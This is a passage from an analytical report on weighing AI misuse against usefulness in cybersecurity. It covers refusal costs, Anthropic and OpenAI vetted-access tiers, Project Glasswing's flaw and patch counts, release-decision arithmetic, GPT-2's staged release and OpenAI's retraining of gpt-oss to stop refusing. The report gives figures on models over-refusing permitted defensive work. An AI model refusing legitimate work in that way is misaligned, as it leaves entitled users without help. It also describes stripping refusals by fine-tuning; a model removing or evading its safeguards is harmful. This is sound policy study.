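How much a refusal hinders a legitimate user depends on what the user does next. Many people rephrase the request, as some did in RAND's trial of practice cyberattacks. If the second attempt works, they have lost only a minute, but a refusal can also make the next attempt less likely to succeed. Yang and colleagues found that models fully answered 75.3% of ambiguous requests at the start of a conversation, but only 57.8% when the conversation already contained refusals of the same request. The researchers wrote those refusals themselves, so the effect in real conversations may differ. A user who knows to start a new conversation will probably lose less than one who keeps arguing.

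Automated work is more fragile. Weidener and colleagues point out that when a model coordinates a series of scientific programs, a refusal at any step ends the whole process. If a job needs 20 requests and a filter blocks 2% of them independently, about a third of jobs will fail. A late refusal also wastes the user's time and money, and it may not prevent the harm. In CyberDualEval, the filter stopped GPT-6 Astra almost immediately in 863 of 865 refusals, while Claude Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens before a refusal. In 12 cases, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already produced a working demonstration or attack before the refusal.

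Other users switch to a different model. Saebo and colleagues recount that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face found that leading models refused to help with critical defensive work, so it used open-weight models instead. These were a reasonable substitute. The three open-weight models in CyberDualEval each refused at most ten of 1,290 requests, and they completed 62–68% of the safe tasks that the researchers could check, more than any closed model. They also completed 59–64% of the risky ones, so attackers had the same alternative. Hugging Face had the staff and equipment to run its own models, but a school or a small hospital may not.

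Users who leave also distort a developer's own statistics. If biologists give up on a model because it keeps refusing them, the model will refuse a smaller share of traffic, and the developer may think its safeguards have improved. The same thing happens when people stop asking questions they expect it to refuse.

Finally, a refusal rate counts a refused homework question the same as a refused request from a team trying to get an attacker out of a hospital's network. Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which would have given some idea of how much refusals hindered the teams, but their paper reports no result. Researchers could measure this effect the same way they measure uplift, although none of these studies did. They would randomly give some defenders a model with its safeguards on and others the same model with fewer, then compare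 how many flaws each group fixes.

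## Vetted access for security professionals

The students at the defence competition had permission for their work, but they couldn't prove it in a request. Vetted access lets people make their case beforehand. The developer then loosens the safeguards as far as their work requires, keeps records of how they use the model, and can withdraw access.

Anthropic and OpenAI run the two main programmes. Anthropic's grew partly out of Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to a powerful model to find software flaws. Glasswing's results are the best public evidence of how useful such access is.

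### How vetting changes the odds

Suppose 10,000 people apply for looser safeguards and 100 of them are attackers. If the developer approves 90% of the honest applicants and 5% of the attackers, it lets in 8,910 defenders and 5 attackers. About one approved user in 1,800 is an attacker, compared with one applicant in 100. Blocking ambiguous requests from approved users would hinder far more defenders for each attacker stopped, which is the case for loosening their safeguards. But the five attackers can do more than they could with the public version, so the added danger depends on both their number and how much more they can do.

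A developer can't easily find out how many applicants are attackers, because an attacker with a convincing application looks like a defender until they do something wrong. Documents are also better evidence of skill than of good intentions. A certificate in penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) shows that someone knows how to break into systems, but not that they will only do so with permission.

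An honest applicant may also turn dishonest later, or a criminal may steal their account, which is worth more than an ordinary one. Both companies therefore have strict rules on account security. Logs help the companies investigate afterwards, but the log of an authorised break-in can look just like the log of a crime, because the only difference may be whether the system's owner agreed.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

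Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a merger of two programmes on 6 October. Under Project Glasswing, organisations that maintain critical software could use Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest family of models for cyber work. The original Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. The new programme covers all three families, while Anthropic's generally available models still block most cyber work.

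Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page for applicants, sets out three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, writing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems |
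| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Verified identity and a description of the work | Proof of an established testing team or firm | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks the Red Team tier doesn't allow |
| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

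The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the type of applicant. A company's own testing team must name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and document the company's security programme, for example with a recognised certificate. It must also show its skill, for example with published research. A specialist testing firm can qualify with a single credential, such as an industry accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a document from a recent job.

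Organisations in the upper two tiers must also attest that they carry out background checks, control their staff's devices and restrict outgoing network traffic. Anthropic has only their word for this, although a false attestation would give it grounds to remove the organisation.

By default, Anthropic retains the data of everyone in the programme to watch for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. The programme also normally requires that people can review whatever the automated monitoring flags. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't support such reviews, so most Bedrock customers can't join yet.

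Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier. Approval does not change the safeguards on other subjects, such as biology.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier. Most of the defensive work at a company that runs a power grid fits the lowest tier, so such a company doesn't automatically belong in Specialized Access.

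### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, changed several times in a few months. After the release of GPT-5.5, CyberScoop reported three levels of access: the ordinary model, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks. All three were part of Daybreak, a new security initiative. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, Daybreak also included a tool for finding and repairing flaws and a project to fix open-source software.

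In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on some general-purpose models for defensive work such as reviewing code and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, including attacks on systems the user has permission to test. OpenAI measured how often its models would respond to advanced requests, such as building an attack from several flaws:

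| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference for this kind of work, but the test leaves out the ordinary defensive tasks that Blue is for. The figure for GPT-5.6-Cyber also indicates the danger of approving the wrong person. An attacker who got into Red would go from getting almost no help with such requests to getting help with nearly all of them, although a completed request isn't necessarily a working attack.

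Most of the increase comes from permission rather than ability. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into attacks. It did worse on another, and also at finding flaws and writing reports about them. OpenAI thinks the reports were weaker partly because of their length.

OpenAI has since become more cautious with its strongest models. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but face standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. Red users get fewer refusals from all six models and can use GPT-5.6-Cyber. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval. Even approved users have to turn on the looser safeguards themselves.

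Anthropic does the opposite with its lowest tier, which includes its most capable models but restricts what people can do with them. A volunteer who maintains open-source software can therefore use Claude Mythos 5.2 for approved defensive work, but does not get looser safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Giving customers results instead of the model

A school or a small clinic is unlikely to employ anyone who could pass these checks or make much use of the access. It can still benefit if an approved security company uses the model on its behalf. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner programme in which firms such as Accenture and Cloudflare use Daybreak models in their work for customers, without giving those customers access to the models.

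Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains why services that give customers only a finished result, such as a suggested patch, are safer than products that let them prompt the model freely. Free prompting gives customers much more opportunity to steer the model towards an attack. Anthropic accepts applications for the restricted services but not yet for products that allow free prompting.

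Restricting the output doesn't remove all the danger. Anthropic's scanning tool, Claude Security, uses Mythos 5 to examine a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. It is meant for code the customer owns, but anyone can download open-source code, and Anthropic doesn't explain in the announcement how it checks ownership. A dishonest customer might get a list of flaws in software that other people depend on, but would still need another tool or their own skill to turn a flaw into an attack.

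### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the 7 April launch announcement, named 11 outside partners that would get Claude Mythos Preview, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. The aim was to fix important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 organisations in June and predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Once attackers have such models, they can exploit any flaws that are still unfixed, so the speed of repair matters as much as the number of flaws found.

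Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. An update of 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives these figures for flaws rated high or critical in severity:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
| Found to be real and serious | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) |
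| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The checks show that the model was good at recognising real flaws but often overrated their severity, since about 31% of the real ones were not serious. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 suspected flaws and estimated that nearly 3,900 were real and serious. With 1,752 flaws checked, chance would shift that rate by only about two percentage points. But the estimate assumes that the unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones. If the reviewers started with the most convincing cases, the true total would be lower.

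The 530 reported flaws include about 175 unconfirmed ones that only the model had rated serious, because some maintainers had asked for every finding without waiting for a check. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

Only the patches in the last row directly reduce the danger to the software's users, and only once installed. The project looks about 80 times as productive when measured by suspected flaws as when measured by patches. Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before details become public, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers already had more reports than they could handle.

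### Why finding more flaws may not get more fixed

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers with a few hours to spare. Suppose they have $H$ hours a month and receive $n$ reports, a share $v$ of which are real. If checking a report takes $t$ hours and fixing a flaw takes $h$ hours, and they check every report before fixing anything, then

$$\text{flaws fixed per month} = \min\left(vn,\ \frac{H-tn}{h}\right)$$

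as long as checking leaves some time over. Take a maintainer with 40 hours who needs one hour per check and five per fix, and assume all the reports are real. With 5 reports a month, the maintainer fixes all 5. With 10, checking takes 10 hours and leaves time for 6 fixes. With 20, there is time for only 4.

Better discovery can therefore reduce the number of repairs. A real maintainer would probably stop reading reports and start fixing flaws, but might then miss the most serious report. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Until a flaw is patched, any attacker who finds it independently can exploit it, and each person who learns about it could leak it.

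Organisations that scan their own code fix vulnerabilities much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used Claude Security, then running on the generally available Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference in speed largely to these companies repairing their own software. A weaker model that anyone can buy may therefore prevent more harm when a well-staffed company uses it than a stronger model whose findings go to volunteers.

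### The totals in October and November

The October figures are much larger. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scanning found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of the combined total had so far been rated high or critical.

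About 96% of that total comes from partners, who did their own counting and mostly haven't published details. The data came from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate would be reasonable if the other partners had similar results, but organisations with a lot to report may have been more likely to answer. Partners can repair their own code, so they have probably fixed a larger share than the open-source maintainers have, but the report doesn't include the number of fixes.

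The open-source figures are smaller but easier to follow over time. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the totals to a security mailing list in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November. These include flaws of every severity:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
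| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. At the average pace since May, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it, even without new reports. This estimate is too pessimistic because some reports are false alarms or describe flaws that maintainers will decide not to fix, and Anthropic doesn't hear about every patch.

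The new figures also test Anthropic's first explanation for the small number of patches in May. By November, the 90 days had passed for every flaw reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, they would cover only 39% of them, so the shortage of time to check and repair flaws must explain much of the gap. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and started offering critical infrastructure operators help from its engineers.

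VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, gives a harsher count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217 vulnerabilities marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings and compared them with all 37,966 suspected flaws. That comparison makes the project look worse than it is, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. VulnCheck also says that Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, which may explain why Anthropic's own total is 629.

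VulnCheck has a better argument about accuracy. Anthropic reported in November that 94.2% of reviewed flaws were real, but this includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and ones that maintainers don't intend to fix. Reporting those does little good. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) also cites Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl. Stenberg looked at 34 reports from Anthropic and judged that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity.

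One project's rate can't disprove an average across thousands of findings, and the two rates measure different things. The 94.2% comes from security firms that reviewed the flaws before anyone reported them, but Anthropic now also sends unreviewed reports to maintainers who ask for them, and had sent almost 5,000 in bulk by October. Maintainers learn of flaws sooner this way, but must do the checking that the security firms would otherwise have done.

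### Whether other tools would have found the same flaws

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with existing tools. Without a comparison, nobody can tell how many of the flaws Mythos found would have been missed by other tools. Automated testing programs and older AI models also find flaws, and some of these tools are cheap and need no vetting.

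Anthropic's best reply is that Mythos found flaws that other methods had missed for years. One was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Another had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. These examples prove that the model can find flaws other methods miss, but Anthropic chose them, so they don't show how often it does.

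Mozilla's results come closer to a measurement. Mozilla found over ten times as many vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview as it had two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. But it may also have spent more time and money on the second search, and the comparison leaves out other companies' tools.

Some evidence also suggests that others were finding the same flaws. In an earlier analysis, VulnCheck noticed that several patches in Anthropic's ledger were older than Anthropic's reports. In one case, a company called AISLE had already found and fixed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL. By November, Anthropic had marked about 1,650 (22%) of the ledger's 7,349 entries as duplicates. Some may be flaws that its own models found twice, but VulnCheck suspects the duplicates arise because other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait.

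A fair test would run Mythos, an older model and the standard tools on the same code with the same budget, and reviewers would check the results without knowing which tool produced them. The flaws that only Mythos found would show its added benefit, at least for discovery.

VulnCheck also argues that the flaws may not be very dangerous. It linked 442 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and found that attackers had exploited only two. This evidence is ambiguous, because exploitation would also be rare if maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers learned about them.

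### Commercial interest

Anthropic has a commercial reason to publicise large numbers, because the free credits introduce organisations to a model that later costs them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Several partners sell security products and are likely to gain from stories about dangerous software. VulnCheck wondered whether the launch was mostly marketing, though it sells vulnerability data and also benefits from the attention.

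The ledger gives outsiders some protection against exaggeration. For each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the flaw's details. Changing the details would change the hash, so when Anthropic reveals a flaw, anyone can check that the description hasn't changed. Anthropic also publishes the low patch counts that its critics quote. But the ledger covers only Anthropic's own scans, so outsiders can't check the partners' 129,000 findings this way.

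### Who is left out

Both companies limit individual applicants to the lowest tier. OpenAI said in August that Blue and Red were open to approved individuals as well as organisations, but its current rules let individuals apply only for Blue, with a few exceptions for people who already have greater access. The restriction has a purpose, because an employer can supervise its staff and has more to lose if one of them commits a crime. But it also excludes from the higher tiers some of the people who find flaws in other companies' products and have no employer to vouch for them.

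How much they lose depends on the programme. Anthropic's Defense Access lets an independent researcher check whether a flaw is real, which is often enough to report it. OpenAI lets researchers write a demonstration attack only under Red, although some companies won't take a report seriously without one. A solo researcher can't easily get a higher level of access through Anthropic's rules for small firms, because a firm without other credentials needs at least two certified testers. A university or an open-source foundation could perhaps apply on behalf of researchers it knows, much as Longpre and colleagues proposed for the safe harbour.

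Safeguards can still block permitted work after a user is approved, as both companies warn. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.5-Cyber failed to complete 42.7% of advanced requests even though its users had passed the stricter checks. Security researchers complained, and OpenAI reduced the figure to 5% in the next version. Some of the refusals may still have been sensible, since one of the requests OpenAI published was for a tool to extract protected browser data from a Mac, which would be as useful to a thief as to a tester.

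The US government's part in reviewing applications for Specialized Access is harder to assess. Anthropic's rules for applicants don't give the government's criteria or name the organisations in the tier, and its Glasswing announcements didn't name most members either. A foreign company that is turned down may not know whether the problem was its security or its nationality. It makes sense to keep some names secret, because criminals could use a full list to choose whose accounts to steal. But Anthropic and the government could still publish their criteria, or the number of acceptances and rejections for each country.

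### Misuse by approved users

Neither the two programmes' help pages nor the August announcements give the number of approved users who have misused their access. Without that number, a developer can describe how strict its checks are but can't show outsiders how well they work.

The number of accounts a developer has closed would be a first measure of abuse by approved users, though, like the counts in threat reports, it depends on how much misuse the developer notices. A random audit would be better. If reviewers examined the records of 1,000 approved users and found no abuse, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all approved users were abusing their access, provided the reviewers could recognise abuse. To recognise it, they would have to ask the owners of the tested systems whether they had agreed to the tests.

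## Weighing misuse against usefulness in a release decision

After testing, a developer may have an uplift estimate with a wide interval, jailbreak results, a refusal rate and a count of flaws that vetted users have found. It still has to decide whether to offer the model to everyone, to vetted users or to nobody. A general release usually does more good than a vetted one but also reaches more attackers, so the developer needs some way to compare the added benefit with the added risk.

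### A simple calculation

One approach is to express the benefit and harm of each option in the same unit, such as money, and subtract:

$$\text{net value} = B - N \times s \times u \times H$$

Here $B$ is the benefit the release adds, $N$ is the number of would-be attackers, $s$ is the share of them who obtain the capability, $u$ is the uplift, and $H$ is the harm each successful attack does.

Take an invented case with 1,000 would-be attackers and 10 units of harm per success:

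| | General release with safeguards | Vetted release |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 120 | 40 |
| Attackers who obtain the capability | 100 (10%) | 5 (0.5%) |
| Net value if uplift is 5 points | 120 − 50 = 70 | 40 − 2.5 = 37.5 |
| Net value if uplift is 15 points | 120 − 150 = −30 | 40 − 7.5 = 32.5 |

General release wins at an uplift of 5 points, and vetted release wins at 15. They tie where the extra benefit of general release equals its extra harm:

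$$u^* = \frac{B_{\text{general}} - B_{\text{vetted}}}{N H\,(s_{\text{general}} - s_{\text{vetted}})} = \frac{80}{950} \approx 8.4 \text{ points}$$

The interval from the small invented uplift trial, about −7 to +17 points, includes both answers. To lower its upper end to 8.4 points with the same success rates, the researchers would need about 700 people in each group instead of 60.

Withholding the model has a net value of zero, because it adds neither benefit nor harm. At an uplift of 15 points, withholding is better than general release but worse than vetted release, which remains better than withholding until uplift reaches 80 points.

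A developer that hosts its model can also correct a mistaken release decision. If the figures in the table are for one year, a developer that chooses general release when the uplift is 15 points loses 62.5 units over the year. If it discovers the mistake after three months and switches to vetted release, it loses about 16. Monitoring after release is therefore valuable, provided the developer acts on what it learns.

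### What the evidence can fill in

Outside researchers can supply some of these numbers much better than others.

| Term | Evidence from outsiders | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Flaws that vetted users fix; tests of how often safeguards block harmless requests | The value of ordinary use, in the same unit as harm |
| Number of would-be attackers | Almost none | The number itself |
| Share who obtain the capability | Jailbreak tests; audits of vetted users | How hard real attackers would try |
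| Uplift | Randomised trials, with capability tests as a rough guide | Uplift for skilled attackers and for the worst tasks |
| Harm per success | Expert judgement | The average over real attacks |

Nobody has measured how many would-be attackers there are or how much harm a successful attack causes on average. Even the benefit is mostly unmeasured. For example, Project Glasswing's patch counts don't show how many flaws people would have fixed anyway.

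These gaps can matter more than an imprecise uplift trial. If there were 10,000 would-be attackers instead of 1,000, general release would be worse than vetted release at any uplift above 0.84 points. If there were only 100, general release would be better at any uplift up to 84 points. A developer that doesn't know whether there are 100 attackers or 10,000 therefore can't settle the decision, even with a perfect trial.

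The developer can still calculate how many would-be attackers it would take to change the decision. At an uplift of 5 points, general release is the better choice unless there are more than about 1,700. Police and intelligence analysts may be able to say whether that number is plausible, even if they couldn't have produced an estimate. If the decision is the same for every plausible number of attackers, the developer doesn't need a better estimate.

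The calculation also helps with decisions about safeguards. Suppose uplift is 15 points and a stricter filter would cut the share of attackers who get through in a general release from 10% to 5%. The harm would fall from 150 units to 75. General release would then be better than vetted release, as long as the filter reduced the benefit to legitimate users by less than 12.5 units, or about a tenth of the total. A developer that measures only jailbreaks can't tell whether the filter meets that condition.

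Multiplying averages can be misleading, though. Suppose the 10% of attackers who get past the safeguards are the most skilled ones, and the model raises their chance of success by 15 points but a novice's by only 5. A developer that ran its trial on novices would predict 50 units of harm from a general release, when the true figure is 150. A developer could also overestimate the harm, because some experts need no help from the model.

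### Fixed thresholds instead of weighing

Developers' safety frameworks mostly avoid weighing misuse against usefulness. They define dangerous levels of capability in advance and require stronger safeguards for a model that reaches one. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who worked at OpenAI, describe the company's Preparedness Framework in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Under this framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI must then have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. The model's usefulness does not affect whether it reaches the threshold.

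A developer needs fewer unknown numbers to apply a threshold than to weigh misuse against usefulness, since it doesn't have to guess how many attackers exist. Thresholds also offer some protection against self-deception. When weighing, a company that wants to release a model can choose convenient values for whatever it hasn't measured. It has less room to do this if it fixed its threshold months earlier.

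This protection depends on outsiders being able to see the threshold. METR (2025) found that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability, such as which expert scores a model would have to exceed. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. It also described its classification as a holistic process based on test results, likely attackers and available safeguards. An outsider therefore couldn't check whether OpenAI had applied a fixed rule or made a new judgement. METR suggests that a developer could update its thresholds regularly, as long as it shows them to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests.

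The main argument for weighing is that a threshold can lead to the wrong decision even when the measurement is right. In the invented example, suppose the developer restricts a model to vetted users once uplift reaches 10 points. At 9 points it would choose general release, with a net value of 30, although vetted release would have a net value of 35.5. If the benefit of general release were 300 units instead of 120, the developer would still restrict the model at 11 points, although general release would have a net value of 190. Whoever chose 10 points must have had some idea of how much harm they would accept for the benefit, so they had already weighed the two, but less openly.

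Weighing expected harm against benefit works poorly for rare catastrophes, however. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 successful attacks do 1 unit of harm and the other does 9,001. The average is 10 units, as in the example. A developer that studied 100 past attacks would have a 90% chance of seeing only small ones, in which case it would estimate the average at 1 unit. At an uplift of 15 points, it would then value general release at 105 units, although the true value is −30. More data on past attacks wouldn't help if the worst kind has never happened.

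Even an accurate average would be an incomplete guide, because a society can recover from 9,001 minor break-ins more easily than from one epidemic that does the same total damage. The epidemic's victims also get nothing from the time other people save on programming. These are good reasons to keep firm thresholds for biological weapons and other potential catastrophes, and to weigh harm against benefit where the harm is frequent enough to measure. Cyberattacks don't fit neatly into either category, since most do limited damage but one on a power grid could kill many people.

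### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

The uplift in the calculation depends on what attackers already have. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success with a search engine alone, 14% with a model that anyone can download and 15% with the new model. The new model's uplift is 5 percentage points over the search engine but only 1 point over the downloadable model, and marginal risk is based on the 1-point difference.

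According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. It also warns that a comparison made on the day of release can't determine how much harm an open-weight model will do, because people can retrain the model afterwards.

The baseline also rises with every release. If ten releases in a row each add 1 point of uplift, and every developer considers anything below 2 points acceptable, all ten pass even though together they add 10 points. If the developers had measured from the original baseline, the ninth release would have taken the total past 8.4 points, where vetted release becomes the better choice.

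The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the review by Bengio and colleagues, calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. It proposes first setting a stable limit on tolerable risk, then judging each marginal increase against it. It adds that better defences, such as software companies repairing flaws faster, can keep marginal risk low as models improve, so the limit needn't stop progress.

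A limit on the total does little if only one developer applies it. If that developer withholds the tenth model, the first nine are still available, and a rival may release something similar the following month. A limit would work only if several developers or a government enforced it.

### Why open weights change the calculation

Open weights increase both usefulness and the risk of misuse. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists broader access and greater customizability among the distinctive properties of open weights. These properties make a model more useful, but almost any attacker with suitable hardware can also obtain its full capability.

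Suppose open release raises the benefit in the invented example from 120 units to 150 and lets all 1,000 attackers obtain the capability. Its net value is then 150 − 10,000$u$, which is negative if the uplift $u$ is above 1.5 percentage points. Open release is worth more than general release with safeguards only if uplift is less than a third of a percentage point. A trial would need more than 60,000 people in each group to measure uplift that precisely.

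Developers rely on marginal risk, which is the harm a new open model adds to what attackers can already do. They argue that the model's benefits outweigh this harm if attackers can already download one that is just as good. The comparison has to be with other open models, because attackers would have to get past the safeguards on an equally capable hosted model.

Since an open release can't be reversed, a developer may prefer to release in stages and learn from each version before publishing a stronger one.

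### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in stages. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI published four versions over nine months. The smallest, with 124 million weights, came out in February 2019. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and then the full model with 1.5 billion.

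Between stages, OpenAI gave researchers at four institutions access to larger versions. Two universities studied bias and automatic detection of machine-written text, while Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied misuse.

The Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of news stories that GPT-2 had continued from the opening of a real *New York Times* article. Readers considered the best samples from the 355-million version credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger versions about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the figure for real articles. The researchers had picked these samples by hand, so they ran a second study with automatically produced text. Again, the last increase in size made less difference than the one before it. This early measurement of marginal risk suggested that publishing the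 largest version would add little to the danger from the version already available. But the research didn't measure harm, because readers may find a story credible without changing what they believe or do.

Terrorism researchers at Middlebury retrained GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it could produce text consistent with a particular ideology. The retraining also made the text harder for an existing detector to recognise. This finding mattered especially for an open release, because OpenAI couldn't prevent anyone from doing the same.

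OpenAI tried to gauge how many would-be attackers there were by monitoring online forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse but no direct evidence of actual misuse, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Those involved seemed to lack the skills to do much. Solaiman and colleagues added that skilled criminal groups and governments are harder to observe. The monitoring therefore gave some reassurance about amateurs but very little about the attackers who could have done the most damage.

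Meanwhile, two groups of students independently replicated GPT-2, and one published its version. OpenAI had been unsure how soon this would happen and mostly couldn't find out how far others had got. Holding back the full model would have prevented less and less misuse as copies appeared.

The low level of misuse doesn't prove that the delay helped, since GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing. Solaiman and colleagues found it "difficult" to weigh harms and benefits before publication, and called for better frameworks. They also saw a conflict between having many partners and keeping the model secure, because each partner could leak it. In a later survey of release methods, Solaiman gives the example of Stability AI. The company planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days.

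OpenAI also chose its own partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board should decide who gets early access to a model. Researchers would then have less reason to fear losing access over an unflattering result. Seven years after GPT-2, developers themselves still normally decide who gets early access.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

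In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The usual safety test for such a model counts how often it refuses dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues argue that this tests the wrong version of the model, because attackers can retrain it. They tried to find out how dangerous the larger model could become if someone retrained it.

They imagined an attacker who had expertise in machine learning and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Playing that attacker, they first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, and its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to almost zero with little loss of ability. They then trained one version on biology problems with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises. These were the results for the retrained versions:

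| Tests | Compared with o3, a leading closed OpenAI model | Compared with existing open models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Generally the best, but often by little |
| SecureBio's biology tests | About the same on average | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Hacking tests | No better on any | Not compared |

OpenAI made two arguments from these results. First, it had judged o3 to be below High capability, so a model that was no better should be below it too. Second, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most biology tests, so releasing gpt-oss would add little risk. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but wouldn't significantly advance what open models could do. OpenAI says this contributed to its decision to release.

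The comparison with other open models was probably too harsh on gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the competitors. An attacker could have improved those too, so the true baseline was higher than the one they measured. But their training dataset was fairly small and their supporting software was simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have achieved higher performance with gpt-oss.

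The baseline also rose during OpenAI's evaluation. At first, OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), two more open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out partway through, and including them confirmed that gpt-oss would not be a significant advance. Both models came out too late for SecureBio's tests. The case for releasing gpt-oss became stronger because two other companies had released their models first. Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider "absolute risk as well as marginal risk", in case a series of small steps takes open models to a dangerous level.

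### What the reviewers of gpt-oss could check

OpenAI showed its methods to METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. These reviewers made 22 recommendations, and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked as urgent. For instance, it added training data on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures and created a new test of that skill.

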